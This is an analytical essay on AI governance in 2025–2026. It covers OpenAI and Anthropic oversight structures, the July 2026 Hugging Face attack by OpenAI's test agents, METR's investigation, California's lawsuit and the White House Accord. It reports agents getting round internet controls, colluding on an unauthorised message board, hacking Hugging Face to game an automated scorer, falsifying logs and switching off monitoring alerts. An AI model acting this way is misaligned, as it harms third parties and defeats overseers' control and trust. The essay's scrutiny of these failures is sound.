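Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on the board. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman three days before. The employees may have admired Altman, but many also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

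By late on Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

No court took away the legal power of OpenAI's directors, but that power covered only the chief executive's job. They couldn't stop staff from leaving for Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI's computers. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a safety-minded organisation with no staff, while its former employees built the same models at Microsoft.

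It isn't clear that safety was the reason for the dismissal. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review it. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that trust had broken down between Altman and the directors, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. WilmerHale also found that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him, later gave a different account, saying that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

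Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's board fired Altman over safety or over a loss of trust, because the company published only a summary of the review, and the directors who commissioned it had joined the board under the deal that brought him back. But the two explanations are closely related. Directors who meet a few times a year know mostly what the chief executive tells them, so they can't oversee safety if they can't trust him.

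The board might have done better with more preparation. It surprised the staff and the company's largest investor, then refused to explain itself, so employees heard mainly from people on Altman's side. If the directors had published their evidence, they might have kept the support of more of the staff.

### What the 2025 restructuring kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the company. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where the charity is registered, can both act to protect charitable assets. After talks with them and objections from civic groups, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in charge. A new corporate structure took effect that October.

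The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's share. It appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. But OpenAI agreed that when directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

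A safety and security committee of the foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he can observe the company's meetings. When the structure took effect, every other director of the foundation, including Altman, was also a director of the company, so a foundation vote to overrule the company's board would have depended mostly on members of that same board.

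Below board level, OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of employees who assess how dangerous its models are. The company's leaders can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends taking that power away from them.

OpenAI now has to tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance, and they can go to court if it breaks its commitments. But they don't work inside the company or decide which models it releases, and California sued only after the Hugging Face attack. Even so, the OpenAI Foundation probably owes its control of the company to the attorneys general.

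### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it tried to solve the problem of control differently. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares and is run by a handful of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Those shares let the trust elect one director at first, then two, and eventually three out of five, a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who came from fields such as AI safety, national security and global development. Trustees serve one-year terms and pick their own successors. The trust has appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board.

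The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive or stop a release themselves. They can appoint directors who might, but those directors may no longer agree with them when a decision has to be made.

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's general counsel told *Time* magazine in 2024 that shares held by Amazon and Google, two of its biggest investors, would not count in such a vote. That makes it harder for the two companies to force a change, but they also supply Anthropic with computing power, which could give them influence without votes. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had no vote on its board in 2023, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped Sam Altman return as chief executive after the board fired him.

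Directors elected by the trust also have to consider shareholders' interests, because a public benefit corporation still has shareholders. People disagree about how much this restrains them. In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a commenter argued that the board could dismiss the chief executive, even if the share price fell enormously, and still win in court, provided it had followed a reasonable process. But he doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

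The 2026 changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy gave the trust a larger role. It must approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports, and since April it can demand a review. If Anthropic justifies a risky decision mainly by pointing out that competitors' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust have to approve the Risk Report. But the board approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the trust, so the trustees couldn't block another change like the removal of the pause promise.

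Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more separate from Anthropic than the OpenAI Foundation is from OpenAI, because the trustees are not also company directors. The foundation has stronger powers because it appoints OpenAI's whole board and its safety committee can stop a release. Neither is publicly known to have forced a chief executive to abandon a model he wanted to release.

### When companies held back

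Developers sometimes restrain themselves without a binding promise, even when it loses them business. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, and lost the contract. The outside pressure in that case was to drop the limit. Anthropic also withheld its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, from general release until it had a version with safeguards.

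Most of the other cases in 2026 followed an accident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. The company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It took these steps after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the same month the company stopped outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

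OpenAI paused again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. The company stopped that run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

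A few days later the public learned that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

By then OpenAI was under pressure. A senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was looking into the whole industry. In June the government had shown with Anthropic's Fable 5 that it could take a model off the market in a day. Another accident in October would have hurt OpenAI far more than delaying a product.

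The August pause is weak evidence of self-restraint because the victim had already exposed the problem. The shelved release is better evidence, since OpenAI's own staff found the fault and the company acted before the model could harm any customer. But nobody knows whether OpenAI would have shelved the release in a year without the Hugging Face attack. The decision could equally mean that internal testing works well when the company fears the consequences of ignoring the results.

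On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to build protections against unauthorised hacking and also urged the federal government to adopt training pauses. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as applying to general release. This is a smaller sacrifice than stopping training.

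Anthropic was also under pressure, though more from the AI safety community than from the government. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company faced mounting criticism from that community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. Its shares jumped on news of the pause. One day's trading proves little, and investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. Still, the rise is some evidence against the claim that a company can't afford to slow down alone, at least for six weeks.

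The delay also went further than the policy required, since Anthropic had nine months earlier removed its general promise to pause. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. No outside body has to agree before he ends it.

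## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, running programs and choosing its next step. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company.

The incident complicates the case for both company and outside control of AI safety policy. OpenAI has more resources for controlling AI than almost anybody, yet its agents attacked another company for days before OpenAI understood what they had done. But outside investigators could have learned very little without OpenAI's records.

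### From a hacking exercise to a real attack

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It gave tens of thousands of agents exercises from the ExploitGym set, in which an agent must break into a target program using one specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated with one another through unauthorised channels.

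Many of the exercises were also impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of them, the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in. An agent with an impossible exercise could admit failure or look for a way to make the automated scorer pass it anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible exercises. They discovered one another, set up a message board and divided up the work. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. They expected the scorer to check whether they had used the specified flaw, but OpenAI had never switched that check on.

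The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July and announced this the next day.

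There are two accounts of how OpenAI found out about the attack, and in both Hugging Face knew first. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. In his version, OpenAI had already investigated internally and asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. This version is more favorable to OpenAI because its staff had found part of the problem themselves.

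### What the best-resourced developer missed

OpenAI's own technical report shows that it missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

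That admission weakens the argument from resources more than the attack itself does. OpenAI could presumably have afforded the monitoring its researchers wanted. If it had lacked the money or skill to watch its agents, the answer might have been to give it, or some larger institution, more of both. But a company that has the resources must still choose to spend them on control, and a company racing its competitors has other uses for its engineers.

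A defender of the argument could fairly reply that a smaller developer would have done worse. Hugging Face also had an easier job in one respect, since it only had to notice intruders on its own machines, while OpenAI had to pick out several hundred misbehaving agents among tens of thousands. These are good reasons to want capable developers, but they don't show that developers should be the only judges of whether their own monitoring is good enough.

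An internal research model that OpenAI had never released also did most of the damage in the attack. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement that the state had joined a coalition of states, wrongly says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. The mistake matters because a law that required government approval only for public releases would not have covered these tests.

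### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, the non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and the two agreed terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, working with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

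Their evidence came mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. To check how complete the new set was, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent writing each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The test was sensible, but it used OpenAI's copy of the board, so it could not detect messages missing from that copy.

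Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's cheating and because they tended to help their "peers".

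### What they could not check

The investigators couldn't run the model that made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data, and OpenAI decided what to provide.

OpenAI also had to agree to the questions the investigation would cover. It examined what the agents did, what reasons they gave, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. It did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. A regulator deciding whether to allow the next training run would probably want those answers most.

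OpenAI asked the investigators to also consider whether the exercises had contributed to the attack. The investigators agreed that they had, because an impossible exercise pushes an agent to look for ways to cheat. The finding is useful, but it also shifts some of the blame from OpenAI's models to a test that other people wrote.

The agents made some of the evidence unreliable by falsifying the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The investigators also looked for subtler cases and found none, but they couldn't rule them out.

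There was also far too much text for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart, and on another occasion it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to favour the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

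### Who controlled the published report

The contract let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The investigators' private report included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public report to 30 to protect its intellectual property. It also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers cannot check this themselves, but the investigators' assurance is much better than one from OpenAI would be.

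Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next accident, and they say with unusual frankness that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. METR had refused a fee, but an investigator who needs the company's permission to get in has a reason to be tactful. OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR for further work in November.

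OpenAI deserves credit for letting them in while its own investigation was still running, and for bringing them back when they asked for more data. But six days was short. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had published an outline of a full investigation in July, which would also look for the cause of the behaviour in training, and acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

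A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the LessWrong forum criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American air crash, and a law to require it after serious incidents if companies won't agree. Aviation is a good model because crash investigators use the manufacturer's engineers and data, but the manufacturer can't choose the questions or edit the findings.

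### How the two accounts compare

OpenAI and the outside team both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside team's was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI covered more topics, including the earlier warning signs and its plans to improve security, while the outside team examined in more detail how the agents had worked together.

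Both accounts attribute the attack mainly to the internal research model. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both relied on OpenAI's data and OpenAI used the outside team's findings in its own report. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

OpenAI seems to differ with Wijk and colleagues on why the agents attacked. EconoTimes summarises OpenAI as saying that the agents were looking for answers to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their exercises had no solution. If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI could store the answers more securely. If they were trying to fool the scorer, the problem is worse, because anyone who judges models by automated tests could face it, including a government laboratory.

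OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The outside team thought one set of filters, which OpenAI had switched off for the exercises, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside the team's scope.

Some of the evidence belonged to Hugging Face, which had its own logs. The outside team compared its transcripts with Hugging Face's public account of when the company cut off the attackers, and the two matched. Victims' records can provide this kind of check whenever an agent attacks somebody else's systems, but not when it compromises the developer's own systems, as these agents also did.

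### The delay in telling Australia

Hugging Face could publicise the attack because it had noticed the intrusion itself, but other victims had to wait for OpenAI to tell them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics from Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that California cites this case to dispute OpenAI's claim that it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

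OpenAI reportedly became aware of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If those dates are right, it waited between ten days and six weeks. Some delay is reasonable, because a company should make sure that the break-in happened and that its own agent was responsible before it alerts a foreign government. But an early warning is useful even before all the facts are known, because it lets officials look for the weakness, close it and work out which data got out.

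Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after cutting off the attackers, but it was reporting damage to its own systems. OpenAI had to decide when to admit that it had damaged somebody else's. A legal deadline for notifying victims would take that decision away from the company with the most to lose from disclosure. A deadline would not have helped Australia in June or July, though, because OpenAI apparently didn't yet know what had happened there.

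### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, could demand records that METR could only request. On 1 October he revealed that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. On 16 November he filed a lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

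He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control, which could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

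The state relies on two legal theories:

- Unfair competition. California law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising close monitoring and secure test environments, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission.
- Public nuisance. This covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and that people who use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments.

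Besides the Hugging Face attack, the state alleges in its case that OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages in May and June to RubyGems, a public software library, and made about 17,000 edits to a wiki. RubyGems had to stop accepting new users for several days in May. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

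Bonta, the California Attorney General, also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes Bonta's complaint that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times.

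If Bonta is right, a state with legal authority over OpenAI got less detail about the Hugging Face attack than three researchers got by invitation. But Bonta also got a count of other incidents, which were outside the researchers' scope. An overseer with both legal authority and the kind of access the researchers were given could have asked for the transcripts of all 80 cases.

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged nuisance and give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the free computing that METR's team used in six days. The court could also count violations in a very different way, such as by treating each misleading statement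 as one. An order that changes how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have, and Pusateri's claim would also cover Google.

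The reply somewhat weakens the argument for exclusion. If every leading developer has had similar accidents, the one with the worst record may just be the one that disclosed the most. OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 that Bonta then used against it. The reply is weaker as a defence of OpenAI's conduct, because rivals' accidents are a reason to apply the same rules to everyone but don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

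No court had ruled on these allegations by late November. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, but it mentions no new step in the case. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring and that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Minnesota's lawsuit exposed the tobacco companies' files in much the same way. Myrow adds that this depends on the case reaching trial, so the public could learn much less if OpenAI settles.

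## The US federal government and the White House Accord of 2026

California sued over the Hugging Face attack. The federal government's main response to that summer's accidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of promises that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Less than four months earlier, his administration had shown that it could make a safety decision itself when it took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in a day. But it chose to leave most such decisions to the developers.

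### From a duty to report to voluntary tests

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government and hand over the results of its safety tests. The order gave officials no power to block a model.

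Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order, reprinted by CustomsMobile, which told his advisers to undo what agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days. The plan called for removing "onerous regulations", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on its later testing order. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal funds, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins. They expected the order to face legal hurdles.

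The administration became more interested in testing once models could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The June 2026 order allows developers to volunteer their most capable models for government examination before release. An anonymous blog post, *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), says that the National Security Agency must also write classified tests of models' hacking ability. It claims that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May after David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, intervened, which would mean that even voluntary testing had powerful opponents.

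In early August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. They have reason to be, since a company that wasn't at the meeting can't easily prepare for tests it hasn't read about.

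Unlike in 2023, officials now have the chance to test a model themselves before the public gets it, but they no longer have a right to information from a developer that doesn't want to take part.

### The four clauses

The executives who signed the Accord were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon both develop AI models and supply computing power to other developers.

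The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord's text. Under the first clause, each company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this requirement to accidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other people's systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

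The clause covers training, so it applies to unreleased models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But no company can ensure that a model never hacks anything, and almost all of them can describe their controls as robust. The clause also sets no threshold for test results at which training must stop.

The second clause has each company "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that any problems are fixed. OpenAI staff may already have been doing this. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, employees noticed the danger but couldn't make executives act on it. The Accord leaves each company to decide whether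 its team can halt a training run or only issue warnings.

Under the third clause, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That wording could make the audit very narrow, because the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company monitors one training run in ten, and its monitor catches every escape attempt in those runs. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor operates as intended, even though the other nine runs are not monitored.

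The fourth clause gives final authority to an independent committee of the board of directors. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This could help at a company where directors can stand up to the chief executive. At Meta, however, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace any director who insists on an expensive fix.

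The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, which could get them into legal trouble. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Rivals who agree on a demanding safety test may in effect be agreeing to delay their products, which is usually suspect under competition law.

### What the text leaves open

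According to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, the Accord lacks several features expected of a regulation. It doesn't set qualifications for auditors, define independence, specify a testing method or require the results to be published. No agency supervises the companies, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. The analysis describes the gaps in the auditing clause as understandable in a short voluntary agreement, but also as its main weakness.

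Avani Desai makes the same complaint about auditors in *Schellman CEO* (2026). She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications for auditors would probably bring her business, but her examples are sound. A firm might help a developer design its safety controls and then return as the independent assessor of its own work. Or it might agree to examine only a few of the controls and issue a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. A developer could keep the promise even if its audit was nearly worthless.

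Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods and submit to outside quality checks. She concedes that firms like hers know about governance and evidence, but that other specialists know more about how models behave. A qualification for assessors based only on corporate auditing could exclude the people best able to catch a deceptive model.

Publishing audit reports matters as much as the choice of auditor. The companies' 2023 commitments included public reports on each model. Under the Accord, however, a company may announce that it passed an audit without showing anyone the report, so the public cannot check the claim.

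It is also unclear what happens after a bad result. An auditor might find that a developer's monitoring misses a fifth of the cases in which agents leave their test environment. The auditor has to tell the board committee but has no duty to tell the government. The committee has to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the company may release the model in the meantime.

### The December deadlines

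On 3 December, officials met the six companies to discuss putting the Accord into practice. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review how well they comply with the Accord.

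The dates make the Accord easier to check. If a company has not named an auditor by New Year's Day, journalists can ask why. A board meeting is harder to verify from outside, and a company that only aims to hold one has not broken a commitment if the meeting is delayed until March.

Companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will audit against. The auditor could help write the standards, which might improve them, but it would then be checking controls against rules it had helped draft. The White House called these standards "internal", which suggests that the companies will write them. As of early December, none of the deadlines had arrived.

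### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at the December meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force. When the companies signed the Accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Five days later he announced a larger task force with the broader purpose of keeping America ahead in AI, which his administration now officially calls super intelligence.

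Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. He is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while he was chair, leading to over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits. He therefore knows a system in which companies pay their own auditors and a public board inspects the auditors' work. The Accord also has companies pay their own auditors, but it does not include a public board to inspect the auditors' work.

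His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Sacks takes part as an outsider.

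The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the charter requires the Force to review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and to recommend ways to respond better under existing law. Officials said the Force would treat the industry as mainly responsible for managing AI risks. Trump can extend the Force or pass its work to an agency.

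The Force has already done more than write a report. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), citing Axios, says the Force told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI had been slow to report some of theirs. A task force can't fine a company that ignores it, but several of its members run departments that can cause problems for an AI company.

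The Force gives the same people the jobs of promoting AI and making it safe, and Clayton sees no conflict between the two. He told CNBC that when aviation came to America "we promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and critics complained that the agency was too close to the airlines. Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission two decades earlier for a similar reason.

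The government is also a customer of AI companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight of them to use their systems on its classified networks, according to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on keeping its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and a federal court later blocked the label. An administration that punishes a developer for keeping a safeguard has a conflict of interest when it decides which safeguards developers need. Giving it the final say would remove the companies' profit motive from the decision but introduce a military motive.

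### The administration's case for self-policing

Clayton's main argument is competition with China and other rivals. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, and he thinks a country in the lead can deal with the dangers better. If he is right, that is a reason not to pause development, but a much weaker reason to avoid outside audits. An auditor who did not design a developer's controls can examine its monitoring while training continues, so requiring American developers to hire one would give China no advantage.

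A second argument is that detailed rules become outdated quickly. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, could miss a dangerous model because better training methods can produce one with less computing. The National Law Review's analysis accepts this but concludes that Congress could still require companies to have effective controls, get them tested and give the results to an independent board committee. If the law left most technical details to the companies and their evaluators, it would not need rewriting whenever a new model came out.

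The Accord was also quick. Trump got six signatures in an afternoon, when Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law. It was quick partly because it left the difficult questions for later. Two months after the signing, the companies were still agreeing on dates for hiring auditors.

Clayton adds that consumer protection and product liability laws already cover AI. These laws can compensate people and deter carelessness, but they mostly apply after someone has suffered harm and can show who caused it. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim had good logs and the developer eventually admitted responsibility, but a person whose data leaked through a less visible break-in might never know whom to sue.

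Some of the signatories don't think the Accord is enough either. Amodei called it "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter guardrails. A law might give them an advantage over rivals, but they also have an honest reason to prefer one, because a company that pays for a strict audit and delays a model to fix the problems it finds could lose customers to a company that does neither.

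### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, could give the Accord some legal force. Federal law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that voluntarily promises an audit and doesn't deliver may be deceiving its customers. The FTC would normally have to show that the company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was important enough to affect their choices.

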